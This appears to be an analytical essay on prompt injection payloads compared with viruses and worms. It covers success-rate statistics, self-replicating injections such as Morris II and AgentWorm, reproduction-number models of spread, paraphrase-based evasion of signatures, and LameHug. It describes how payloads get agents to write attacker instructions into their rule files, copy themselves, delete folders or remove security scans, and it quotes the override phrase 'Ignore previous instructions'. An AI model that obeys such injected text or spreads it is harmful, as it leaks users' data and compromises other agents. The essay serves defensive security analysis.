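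Repeated attempts are correlated because the same model processes the same kind of document in the same application. If the model has learned to resist a certain trick, trying it again will rarely help. The average success rate therefore combines cases where a payload has a good chance with cases where it has almost none. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds in a given case, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p varies between cases, the average of (1 − p)ⁿ is higher than (1 − average p)ⁿ for any n above 1, so the measured rate of at least one success is lower than the rate predicted from the average p.

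A simple mixture, in which 37% of cases are immune and each attempt on the others succeeds 7.5% of the time, fits the Opus 4.5 results well. It gives success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at a hundred. Other mixtures could fit these three numbers too. Under this one, ten failures raise the probability that a case is immune from 37% to 56%, so the eleventh attempt is less likely to succeed than the first. If attempts were strictly independent, earlier failures would not change the chance of success.

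None of these results measure repeated exposure to one payload. The test behind the Fable and Opus 5 figures draws on 1,804 different attacks in 37 scenarios, and the card defines its result as the probability that an attacker "finds a successful attack" within a given number of attempts, which implies that the payload changes between attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan's public tracker of model risks counts 15 different attacks, with results from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. For a memory entry that never changes, the correlation between attempts is probably stronger than in these tests, because the tests vary the payload.

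The success rate also depends on the choice of attacks. Gray Swan picked attacks that had transferred well between models, so an average payload should do worse. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's July 2026 success rates for attacks on Opus 5 as 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15. By September, after Gray Swan had added attacks and Anthropic had changed how it ran the test, both rates had at least doubled.

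Another test in the September card uses an attacker that refines its payloads as it goes, making 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without the extra defences against injection, 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If these successes had been spread randomly across the scenarios, nearly all 40 would have had at least one, but only 27 did. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded more often, in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 scenarios, although Fable 5.1 had done better than Opus 5 against the fixed attacks. A success rate for prompt injection against a model is therefore meaningful only for a specified attacker.

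### What a clean test shows

Suppose a security team gives an assistant a suspicious email n times and nothing happens. If the true probability of activation is p, such a clean result has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

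p ≈ 3/n

If a payload fails in all of n independent test runs, the upper limit on its chance of working in any one run is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Sixty runs without a success still allow a 5% chance. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 such runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. The same limit applies to testing suspect messages in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the assistant.

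By this rule, a system that withstood every attack in a published test may still be vulnerable. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which is consistent with a true success rate as high as 1.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Anthropic's browser agent in 129 scenarios, which is consistent with a rate as high as 2.3%. At 2.3%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success. The true rate may be far lower, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish that.

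Even these limits assume independent runs. Sixty runs of one email, with one request in an otherwise empty mailbox, give a limit on p only for that request and mailbox. A team learns more by varying the request, the surrounding documents and the earlier conversation, so that the runs resemble the situations the assistant will meet. Small counts can also suggest a difference that is only due to chance. In the September card, attacks on the smaller Sonnet 5, with its thinking mode off, succeeded in about 12 of 8,000 attempts without Anthropic's injection detectors and about 16 with them. That difference is well within chance, so the detectors probably didn't help the attacker.

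A fully deterministic program, by contrast, does the same thing every time it runs under the same conditions, so an analyst learns nothing new by repeating the run. Conventional malware can also fail to activate, so malware analysts vary the conditions instead.

### Malware that fails to fire

Malware can also seem as inconsistent as a prompt injection payload, because some of it acts only under certain conditions. The Michelangelo virus of 1991 contained a logic bomb, which is code triggered by a set condition. The virus spread all year but destroyed data only on 6 March. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, infected many thousands of Windows machines but did nothing destructive unless it found the right industrial controllers. Some malware stays inactive if it detects signs that it is running in an analyst's laboratory.

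Payloads can contain conditions too. Brodt and colleagues describe injected instructions that take effect only when the user says a particular phrase in a later message. This resembles a logic bomb, but it is less reliable than a date check in a virus because the model has to retain the instruction, recognise the phrase and act on it.

Malware that uses logic bombs or environment checks can also fail to fire, but not by chance. Attacks on a program's memory often do depend on chance, because operating systems load programs at random addresses to make such attacks harder, and an attacker who doesn't know the address may have to guess. If there are 256 equally likely positions, one guess works with probability 1/256, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. If the program restarts at a fresh random address each time, the attempts are independent, and the probability that at least one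 of a thousand succeeds is 98%. The repeated-exposure formula fits these attacks better than it fits prompt injection.

So an unreliable payload differs from unreliable malware only in degree, at least as far as chance is concerned, because chance affects the payload at more steps. In a memory attack, chance typically affects only the break-in, and once the attacker's code has control, it runs like any other code. A payload typically depends on the model's probabilities at every step, from reading a file to sending it.

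The stronger case for a difference in kind is that an analyst can find a logic bomb's condition by reading its code. This may take weeks, but once an analyst has found the comparison with 6 March, they know when the virus will fire and when it won't. Whether a payload works depends on how billions of weights respond to a whole context, and nobody can yet list the conditions under which it will. An analyst can only run the payload many times and estimate how often it works. With the temperature at zero and everything else fixed, the model would be nearly deterministic, and the payload would work like a logic bomb with an enormous, unreadable trigger. This suggests that better tools for understanding models could narrow the gap, so the difference may also be one of degree, though for now a very large one.

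### Whether chance helps the defender or the attacker

An attacker who needs one particular victim can't rely on a payload that works only some of the time. If the attack takes two tool calls and the model independently makes each one half the time, the attack works a quarter of the time. For a payload that copies itself, each failure also reduces the average number of new assistants it reaches. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, and that real attackers rarely get the 200 tries per scenario that its test allows.

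Failed attempts help the defender only if someone notices them. A wrong guess in a memory attack tends to crash the program, which may leave a record. When a model ignores an injected instruction, it usually just writes the summary the user asked for, and nobody is warned unless it also flags the payload.

A low success rate is enough for attackers who don't care whom they hit. At 5%, an email summarized by a thousand agents would compromise about fifty of them on average. Anthropic's card overstates the danger when it warns that the same email "sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarizes it", given the success rates in the same document. Because these agents may all run the same model, the real number could be well above or below fifty. The attacker can find out how many were compromised by sending the email, while each user sees only one result.

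Chance also makes incidents hard to investigate. Suppose an assistant sent a confidential file to a stranger after reading an email, and an investigator gives it the same email again. If p is 5%, there is a 36% chance that the payload will fail in all of twenty replays, and the investigator may conclude that the email was harmless. A malware analyst with a sample can rerun it until they find the conditions that trigger it. To do the same with a payload, the investigator needs the full original context, including the retrieved documents and saved memories, along with the model version and settings. Even then, it would take 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the payload work again.

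The randomness in whether a payload works probably favours the attacker at present, mainly because failed attempts attract so little notice. A company could change this by logging the context of every suspected injection its assistant encounters, including those the model does not follow.

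## Whether payloads spread like viruses and worms

A payload spreads only if the model that reads it copies the instruction into an output that another model will read, and the second model obeys the copy. An injected email can make an assistant leak a file without spreading. Fred Cohen's definition of a virus requires only that it copy itself, but an outbreak also depends on who receives the copies and what their assistants do with them.

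A doctored web page can reach many assistants without copying itself, but the attack ends when the site's owner takes the page down. A self-copying payload has no single source to take down. Its copies also come from people the victim knows, so filtering by sender is less likely to stop them.

### Copying in the laboratory

IBM's *생성형 AI 시스템을 표적으로 삼는 악성 AI '웜'을 개발한 연구진* describes two ways that Morris II, a 2024 email worm, spreads. In the first, the attacker sends an email that ends up in the database the assistant searches when drafting replies. When the assistant later answers someone else, it may retrieve that email, and the model then writes a reply containing private data and a copy of the payload. In the second, the attacker hides the prompt in an image, and the prompt gets the assistant to forward the message to other addresses. The researchers demonstrated the worm in a controlled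 setting with ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA, but didn't test it on any publicly available email assistant.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested self-copying malicious prompts in multi-agent systems, in which several models divide up a task and pass their results to one another. The prompts spread from agent to agent even when the agents didn't share all their messages. These systems are designed to feed one model's output to another, so an attacker only has to get the prompt to copy itself.

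OpenAI's September 2026 post *Self-replicating prompt injections exist* concerns newer models. It describes giving GPT-Red-style attackers one additional goal. According to CBINEWS, the injection also had to get the model to repeat it on a public output channel. In the simplest case, a user asks an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. The email contains an instruction to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message at the end, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant complies, so its reply contains the instruction too.

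Other cases did more damage. Cross reports that a fake system warning led one agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file, and a fake summary of earlier work led another to remove a security scan from a build script. In a test on Slack, a series of messages led the agent away from the user's task step by step until it reposted the injection. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, adds that the Slack test used GPT-5.5, while the email and file attacks came from internal research models based on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

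Cross notes that the published examples, all simulated, show one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents. The payload in the email example wouldn't spread far, because a reply normally goes back to the sender, whose mailbox already holds the message. The copy would reach someone new only if the reply had other recipients or someone forwarded it. The examples show that these models can copy a payload, but they don't show how far the copies would spread.

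### AgentWorm

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, did test longer chains, using OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers as a permanent AI agent with access to files, the command line and more than 50 messaging platforms. OpenClaw keeps each agent's operating rules in a few text files and loads them into the context at the start of every session. The worm is a message that gets an agent to add the attacker's instructions to one of these files. From then on, the agent performs the attacker's task whenever a session starts and passes the instructions on to other agents through shared channels.

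The researchers compared three routes. An infected agent could share a link to a web page holding the instructions, recommend a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or write the instructions out in a message. They ran each combination of five models, three routes and three harmful tasks 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. The infected agent could talk to its target for up to eight turns and start over twice. A trial succeeded only if the target saved the payload to its file, performed the harmful task after a restart, and included the payload in its answer to a later routine request.

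| Model | Saved the payload | Performed the task | Passed the payload on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Overall, 63% of the trials succeeded. The success rate was 82% for the add-on, 55% for written instructions and 51% for links. A version adapted to Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, so the weakness isn't limited to OpenClaw.

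The last column understates how contagious the worm is, because an agent can pass on the payload without performing the harmful task. Kimi-K2.5 often blocked the harmful command after a restart, yet 55% of its trials produced an agent that spread the payload. Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". In a smaller test with four of the models, they used OpenClaw's settings to block the commands that the tasks needed. No agent then performed its task, so an owner who looked only for damage would have concluded that the defence had worked. But 70% of the agents still passed the payload on, compared with 76% without the restriction.

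The researchers also let the worm run through chains of up to five steps. It spread an average of 4.8 steps as an add-on, 4.1 as a link and 3.0 as written instructions. With an add-on or a link, the agent copies only a pointer. The payload stays in the marketplace or on the attacker's page and is identical for every victim, so removing it would prevent new infections by that route. Written instructions come closest to a virus because the agent reproduces the payload itself, but each model rewords them a little and they become less effective as they spread.

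### The reproduction number

Whether such a chain grows or dies out depends on the reproduction number, R. It is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes before someone cleans it, in a population where no other host is infected. Suppose an infected email assistant is one that has sent out an intact copy of the payload, and suppose it does so once. Then

R = recipients × share with assistants × share processed × share obeyed × share copied intact × share sent without review

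As in the activation chain, each share is a fraction of only the cases that got past the previous step. "Sent without review" means nobody checks and stops the outgoing message. The numbers below are invented to show how the product of the shares behaves.

| Factor | Cautious setting | Permissive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients of each infected message | 10 | 10 |
| Recipients who have an assistant | 40% | 40% |
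| Messages the assistant processes | 50% | 50% |
| Payloads the model obeys | 20% | 80% |
| Payloads it copies intact | 80% | 80% |
| Copies sent without review | 50% | 100% |
| **R** | **0.16** | **1.28** |

In the cautious setting, one infected assistant causes 0.16 new infections on average, those cause 0.16² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

1 + 0.16 + 0.16² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 1.19

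An attacker who infects 100 assistants directly would therefore gain only about 19 more from copying. The total rises steeply as R approaches 1, from 2 cases per seed when R is 0.5 to 10 when R is 0.9.

In the permissive setting, each generation is on average larger than the one before, so the spread can continue until it runs out of new assistants. It can also die out early, because an infected assistant may infect no others. If the ten recipients respond independently, an outbreak from a single seed dies out about 56% of the time. With ten seeds, the chance that all ten outbreaks die out is about 0.3%.

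Human review could greatly reduce R in this example. If people stopped half of the outgoing copies, R would be at most 0.8 even if every model obeyed every payload. But people are poor reviewers of routine requests. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* discusses a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding assistant and were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative, and spotting a strange paragraph in an email is a different task from judging a command. If reviewers checked every message in the permissive setting and caught 13.6% of the copies, R would fall only to 1.11.

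The share of payloads that models follow is the hardest factor to estimate. Using OpenAI's rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the permissive setting would give an R of 0.06. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios with the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. Those figures count scenarios in which an attacker who could keep adjusting the attack eventually succeeded, so an email that stays the same for every recipient would probably succeed less often.

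Tests of OpenClaw have had mixed results. Willison describes a public challenge in which people emailed an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. The agent's instructions included a rule never to modify its own files because of an email. Zhang and colleagues tried similar rules with four other models, and these reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%. The model may explain much of the difference, but the attacks also differed. A worm that holds a conversation in a group chat has more chances to persuade an agent than a stranger's email does. A request to reveal a secret is also more obviously suspicious than a request to update a setup file.

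An average R can also hide local outbreaks. If a quarter of all companies use a model that follows 80% of payloads and the rest use one that follows none, the average is 20%, and R for the whole population is 0.32 even without review. But people write mostly to colleagues, and colleagues tend to have the same assistant. Inside a company with the vulnerable model, R would be 1.28, so the payload could spread there even though it would die out elsewhere.

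### The AgentWorm projection

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, roughly the number active in April 2026. They used an SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible) model, in which a cleaned agent can catch the worm again. Each cycle, every infected agent contacts five others and infects each uninfected one with a probability equal to the measured success rate, while owners clean 5% of infected agents. The infection levels off at about 95% of all agents with Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models, and at about 97% with Minimax-M2.5. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents every cycle, between 37% and 58% of all agents would be infected at any time.

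The curves carry the label R₀, the usual symbol for the reproduction number, but the values are new infections per cycle, 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. The usual number counts every infection an agent causes until someone cleans it. With a 5% chance of cleaning per cycle, that takes 20 cycles on average, so the per-cycle figure has to be divided by the clearance rate:

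R₀ = 2.0 / 0.05 = 40

The figure for Minimax-M2.5 is 84. Zhang and colleagues also give a ratio that accounts for clearance and ranges from 21 to 32. They calculate it by converting both quantities to continuous rates. For Kimi-K2.5, this gives ln(1 + 2.0) / −ln(1 − 0.05), or about 21. In both versions, a value above 1 means the outbreak grows, and the values here are far above 1. The choice of version matters only near that threshold. With one contact per cycle, a success rate of 63% and half of the infections cleaned each cycle, simple division gives 1.26, which predicts growth, while the conversion gives about 0.7, which predicts that the outbreak dies out.

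The assumptions about contacts matter more than the formula. To cause 40 infections at a success rate of 40%, an agent has to meet 100 uninfected agents during its 20 infected cycles. An agent that talks to the same five peers every cycle can infect five at most. Fixed contacts would slow the outbreak a great deal but would hardly lower the final level of infection. A cleaned agent whose five peers are all infected has only an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of avoiding reinfection in the next cycle.

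That 8% assumes that an agent might give in at every new contact, however often it has resisted before. If instead 40% of agents always gave in and 60% never did, the trials would have measured the same 40% success rate, but no more than 40% of the population could ever be infected. The retries in the trials suggest that real agents fall between these two cases. GLM-5 agents gave in on the first attempt in 48% of trials. If each attempt had been independent, at least 86% would have saved the payload by the third, but only 64% did. The projected 95% is therefore probably too high, even for a population as exposed as the one in the model.

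The model also leaves cleaned agents as vulnerable as before, though an owner who has just removed a worm might well change the settings. OpenClaw's sandbox setting runs the agent's tools in a temporary container, so changes to the rules file disappear when the session ends. The worm never succeeded with the sandbox on. If the sandbox stayed on for every cleaned agent, the outbreak would peak and then end. However, none of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could analyse had it switched on.

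Finally, every agent in the projection uses the default settings and faces the attack in every cycle. The researchers accept that real spread would be slower, because channels carry other messages and people may notice a suspicious request and step in. AgentWorm is also easy to notice, because infected agents keep posting instructions in shared channels. Excessive copying gave away the original Morris worm as well. *The rise of Moltbook* says a coding error made the worm replicate far faster than its author expected, until the network was too clogged to deliver his instructions for removing it.

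The model doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts, so the projection doesn't show how many days or weeks the spread would take. With Minimax-M2.5, the projection reaches near-saturation after seven to eight cycles, which could mean an afternoon in a busy group chat or a couple of months among agents that exchange messages once a week. Cycle length also affects how to interpret the 5% clearance rate, which would describe attentive owners if a cycle lasted an hour but careless ones if it lasted a week.

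### Spread outside the laboratory

None of these demonstrations spread among real users. AgentWorm ran on isolated private networks, IBM says Morris II has never been found in the wild, and OpenAI reports no sign that its self-replicating injections have contributed to any real incident.

The security writer Daniel Miessler expects this to change. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, published in August 2026, he argued that attackers may already be collecting email addresses, web forms and messaging accounts that lead to AI agents, and waiting until enough people have connected an assistant to them. He thinks this could happen in late 2026 or early 2027. He offers no evidence that anyone is waiting, but he is right that adoption matters, because R rises in proportion to the share of recipients with assistants. If that share doubled from 40% to 80%, the cautious setting would still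 have an R of 0.32, so adoption alone wouldn't start a worm where models usually refuse and people review messages.

In October 2026, Anthropic warned of "AI worms" in the other sense, meaning AI models that copy themselves. It said small models might be only months away from spreading this way between poorly secured household devices, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). Michael Bailey, who studies worms and botnets at Georgia Tech, disputes the name even here. He objects in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the researchers split the model across several devices, which is "not like a worm or a virus".

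### Replication and workflow

A sceptic might say that payloads don't replicate the way malware does, and that calling them "self-replicating" overstates the text's role. On this view, an email payload spreads only because a company has allowed its assistant to read and answer incoming mail, and because the mail system delivers the answer.

Classic viruses also depended on people's workflows. Fred Cohen's virus could not spread from a computer whose owner never exchanged files with anyone. If relying on other people's habits kept payloads from counting as viruses, most classic viruses wouldn't count either.

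The reply settles what to call payloads, but the sceptic still has a point about defence. Four of the six factors in R describe the workflow: how many people a message goes to, how many of them have assistants, how much mail the assistants process, and whether anyone reviews what they send. The other two, obedience and accurate copying, depend mainly on the payload and the model. A company can change what its assistant may send, and to whom, with one setting, whereas nobody in the 1980s could change how millions of people exchanged floppy disks.

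The sceptic's view is most convincing when the workflow copies the payload. Many email programs quote the original message in every reply, so a payload can travel down a thread even if no model ever copies it. The program would copy the text whatever it said, so the payload hasn't reproduced itself in Cohen's sense, any more than an email signature has. The next assistant in the thread is exposed either way, because the instruction is in its context. In the formula for R, quoting by default raises the share copied intact to close to 100%.

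Whether a payload spreads like a virus or a worm also depends on the workflow. Håkon Måløy's payload for Copilot in Microsoft Word, which Willison describes, copies itself into documents that people draft from an infected one. Like a macro virus, it needs someone to reuse the document. OpenAI's email payload takes effect when the user asks for a reply, much as ILOVEYOU ran when the recipient opened its attachment. AgentWorm resembles a virus in writing itself to a file that its host loads at startup, and a worm in then moving between agents without human help. If a company switches its email assistant from drafting replies on request to sending them automatically, an unchanged payload that used to spread like a virus can start to spread like a worm.

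## Why a payload has no fixed signature

When AgentWorm spread as written instructions, each model that passed it on changed the wording a little. Such changes are a problem for antivirus software, because a signature works only if copies of a malicious file have something in common.

### What a signature matches

The simplest signature is a hash of the whole file. Identical files have identical hashes, and different files almost never share one, so a scanner can check a file against millions of known malware hashes with hardly any false alarms. But changing any byte produces a completely different hash.

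A byte pattern tolerates more change. The scanner looks for a byte sequence that every copy of the malware shares, such as part of the routine that encrypts the victim's files. Analysts often write these patterns in YARA, a rule language for identifying malware. A rule can combine text strings, byte sequences and Boolean logic, as Portland State University's *YARA and YARA-X* explains. For example, it might match any file that contains two of three given strings. Patterns can also have gaps. The pattern F4 23 [4-6] 62 B4, from YARA's documentation, matches the bytes F4 and 23, then any four to six bytes, then 62 and B4.

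Such rules work because changing the shared features takes work. Malware authors reuse components to save the time of writing and testing new code. Long byte sequences are also distinctive. In random data, sixteen particular bytes would appear at a given position about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. Program code isn't random, but a long sequence from the middle of a virus is still very unlikely to appear in a spreadsheet program.

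### Counting paraphrases

English is much easier to reword than code. "Please send the quarterly report to the finance team before Friday" and "Could accounts have the Q3 write-up by the end of Thursday?" make the same request but share only the word "the".

Suppose a sentence has 20 places where the writer can choose among four expressions with the same meaning. If the choices are independent, the number of versions is

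4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776 ≈ 10¹²

If a one-sentence payload can be worded in about 1.1 trillion ways, a list of 32-byte hashes, one for each version, would take up 35 terabytes. The writer could also reorder the sentence, translate it, or put it in an image or a recording, which would multiply the number of versions further.

This count exaggerates the defender's problem in one respect, because a rule that lists the four alternatives at each place needs only 80 expressions to cover all trillion versions. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* to search the web for injections. They collected known attack phrases and substituted other verbs, targets and identities to produce 3,963 search phrases. But such a rule misses a payload that uses a fifth alternative or a different sentence structure, and the defender can't anticipate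 every wording. Each added alternative also makes the rule match more innocent text. A rule broad enough to catch every way of asking for a file would also match most ordinary requests for files between colleagues.

### Deliberate rewriting

An attacker can reword a payload, and models can alter its wording by accident when they summarise or copy it.

An attacker can test each rewrite and keep the ones that work, and software can automate this. OpenAI says GPT-Red, which it uses for defence, sends a prompt, observes how the model responds and tries again. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary method to make "mind viruses", their term for ideas or goals that spread because the agents that adopt them pass them on. They had a language model, Kimi K2.5, mutate a pool of prompts, scored each prompt on how well it spread to other agents, and repeated the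 process over several generations.

Themes such as consciousness and persistence, and words such as "resonance", "echoes" and "frequency", kept appearing in the evolved prompts, largely regardless of the idea a prompt was spreading (one was whale conservation). Selection can therefore produce shared features that a scanner could look for. But these features would make a weak signature, because the researchers found that they weren't strictly necessary for spread, and some innocent texts contain the same words.

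### Unintended drift

Models also change text without being asked to disguise it. Willison describes compaction, in which an agent running out of room in its context summarises everything so far and continues from the summary. If the context contains a payload, the summary may keep it, reword it or leave it out. These changes affect only copies that a model writes; a mail program that quotes the original message copies it word for word.

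If each copy has a 90% chance of preserving what makes the payload work, and lost function never comes back, the chance that it survives ten copies in a row is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

A wording with a 99% chance of surviving each copy would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten successive copies. Small differences in how well a wording survives copying therefore have a large effect over a long chain.

This suggests that selection would favour durable wordings. Suppose 1% of the copies in circulation have a wording that survives 99% of the time, while the rest survive 90% of the time, and the two are otherwise equally contagious. Each round of copying multiplies the ratio of durable to ordinary copies by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. The durable wording makes up half of all surviving copies after n rounds, where

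(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ = 1, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48

If the ordinary wording survived only half the time, seven rounds would be enough. All this is an inference for payloads in ordinary use. AgentWorm's chains had at most five steps, which is too few for much selection, and the written payload became less effective. In the evolutionary experiment, the researchers did the selecting.

Two other experiments make the inference more plausible, though neither involved prompt injection. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) tested whether identifying marks in an agent's code survive when a model rewrites the code. When Qwen3.6 did the rewriting, it appears to have removed the mark in 52.5% of cases with no accompanying comment, 54.8% with an unrelated comment, and only 11.4% with a comment saying to keep the mark. If successive rewrites were independent, 11% of marks would survive three rewrites with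 no comment, and 70% would survive with the instruction to keep them. A self-copying payload already contains an instruction to preserve its own text, so it may be more durable than ordinary prose.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) followed lineages of models that copied themselves with occasional mutations. One lineage carried a story that had no effect on which copies the researchers selected. The story lost its title, "answer" became "answe", and two deletions cut the story from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. In general, traits that the researchers didn't select for drifted.

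The harmful part of a payload might drift in the same way. Selection favors payloads that spread, and an instruction to steal a file doesn't help a payload spread. It may even slow the spread, since Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas spread less readily than benign ones. After many copies, a worm could lose the instruction to steal but keep the instruction to copy, becoming a chain letter. Its author could then release the original again.

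### Comparison with metamorphic code

Malware authors learned to vary their copies long before language models existed. Polymorphic malware encrypts the same code with a new key each time. A scanner can often detect it by letting the program decrypt itself in an isolated environment and then matching the decrypted code. Metamorphic malware rewrites the code itself, so the scanner has no constant version to recover. Brodt and colleagues call promptware "polymorphic", but a paraphrased payload is closer to metamorphic code because it contains no hidden constant text that a scanner could extract.

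Metamorphic code has to keep doing the same thing, and this can leave traces. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly write a data-stealing program with four parts, which found files, encrypted them, sent them out and connected the other parts. They counted only versions that passed functional tests. When they told the model to depart from its earlier versions, a clustering program left at least 88% of the results ungrouped in three of the four parts. Each working version cost between $0.41 and $0.73. Yet a single static signature caught every version, because the parts had to call one another in a fixed way and the model never changed those connections. The researchers warn that a program written as one block might not have this weakness.

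A prompt injection payload has few such connections. It may have to name something exactly, such as the address where the assistant should send a stolen file or a web page with further instructions. Defenders can match these, and security companies already share lists of malicious addresses. Changing an address takes an attacker only slightly more effort than substituting a synonym. Some payloads need no address, such as a hidden line in a CV that asks for a favourable verdict.

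A paraphrase also only has to persuade a model often enough; it doesn't have to preserve exact behaviour. This gives the attacker more freedom but less certainty about the result. A virus writer can run a new copy of a metamorphic virus to see whether it works, but a payload writer has to estimate a success rate, which may change with the wording. Reliably telling a wording that works 20% of the time from one that works 10% takes about 200 runs of each. Many of the trillion versions in the earlier example would probably fail, but even if only one in a million worked, about a million would remain.

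### LameHug

Malware that uses a language model doesn't necessarily vary. LameHug is a Windows program that steals documents and system information. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* links it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Instead of containing the Windows commands it runs, LameHug sends English instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, a model hosted by Hugging Face, and runs the commands that come back. In principle, the commands could differ every time.

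*From Vibe Hacking to Agentic Threats*, a post by the email security company xorlab, reports that LameHug's model output was identical in 99% of cases, so static signatures still worked. xorlab attributes this to a temperature of 0.1, which LameHug's developers chose to reduce errors. The post draws on a talk by xorlab's researcher Candid Wüest and doesn't explain how the 99% was measured. The code that Wüest (2025) reproduces in *Agentic AI Malware* confirms the temperature. In his later slides, *Unpacking Agentic AI Malware* (2025), he says only "Not much variation" about the output. The 99% figure is therefore plausible, but it rests on a single claim.

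The code also supports a fuller explanation than xorlab's. A temperature of 0.1 raises each token's probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so a token that was twice as likely as another becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. LameHug also sets top-p to 0.1, which makes the engine consider only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to 10%. If the most likely token has a probability of 10% or more, the engine must choose it. Either setting alone would have removed most of the variation.

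The sameness therefore came from how LameHug's developers configured the model, and they had a reason to accept it. In xorlab's own experiments with a program of this type, about 20% of the generated code didn't work even at a temperature of 0.2. The LameHug program file also stayed the same, with a fixed hash and its English instructions inside, and a scanner can match unchanged English as easily as machine code.

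### The same words from three people

Even a scanner that recognised every paraphrase could not classify some sentences by their wording alone. If an assistant's context contains the sentence "forward this to the whole team", whether the assistant should do so depends on who wrote the sentence and what the user has asked for.

| Who wrote the sentence | The user's request | What the assistant should do |
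|---|---|---|
| The user | The sentence itself | Forward the message |
| A colleague, in an email | "Summarise my mail" | Mention the request in the summary |
| A colleague, in an email | "Handle routine requests from my team" | Probably forward the message |
| A stranger, in an email | "Summarise my mail" | Leave the message where it is |

If "this" refers to the stranger's own email, an assistant that obeys the sentence will send it to everyone on the team, so the six words become a self-copying payload.

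Signature matching always classifies the same text the same way. The correct classification differs between the rows, so any rule based only on the text must be wrong in at least one of them. Whether the sentence is malicious depends on who says it and what the task is, so a payload can lack a signature even if its wording never changes.

Under OpenAI's definition, prompt injection occurs when a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model. But knowing where a text comes from doesn't always show whether it is malicious. In a 2026 scan of the public web, Google found site owners who had written instructions asking AI assistants to add relevant context to their summaries. Google considered these benign but noted that a similar instruction to add misinformation would be malicious. A colleague's email may also come from an assistant that a payload has already compromised.

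Antivirus companies have a similar problem with administration tools. Splunk, a security software company, reconstructed the commands that LameHug received and found that they use built-in Windows utilities such as systeminfo and wmic. Administrators use these to examine computers, so a scanner that treated wmic as malware would disrupt their work. LameHug's request to the model also looked like routine administration, and it gave the model the role of a "Windows systems administrator". Splunk's *Analytics Story* therefore recommends detecting LameHug by its circumstances, such as a Python program that contacts Hugging Face and then runs a chain of these utilities.

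Malware defenders also need to know who is acting, and for what purpose, when they deal with dual-use tools. But these tools are an exception among the files that antivirus software handles, and attackers often use them alongside a file that has no legitimate purpose, as in the case of LameHug. A prompt injection payload may consist entirely of ordinary requests. The operating system also records which program and account started a command, so a defender can write a rule that uses this information. An assistant's application usually has information about where each piece of text came from, but a scanner that receives only the text does not.

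### Attackers who reuse their text

Many people who plant injections reuse nearly the same wording. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses and two smaller sources. They replaced details such as numbers with placeholders and grouped texts that shared most of their words. This left 363 templates, of which 54 accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common one, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

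Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reports ten live examples that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for stock phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions". Sewani takes shared templates across several sites as a sign of organised tooling. The larger study supports this only in part. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, but four of the ten most common each appeared on a single host, where one site presumably repeated the same text on hundreds of pages.

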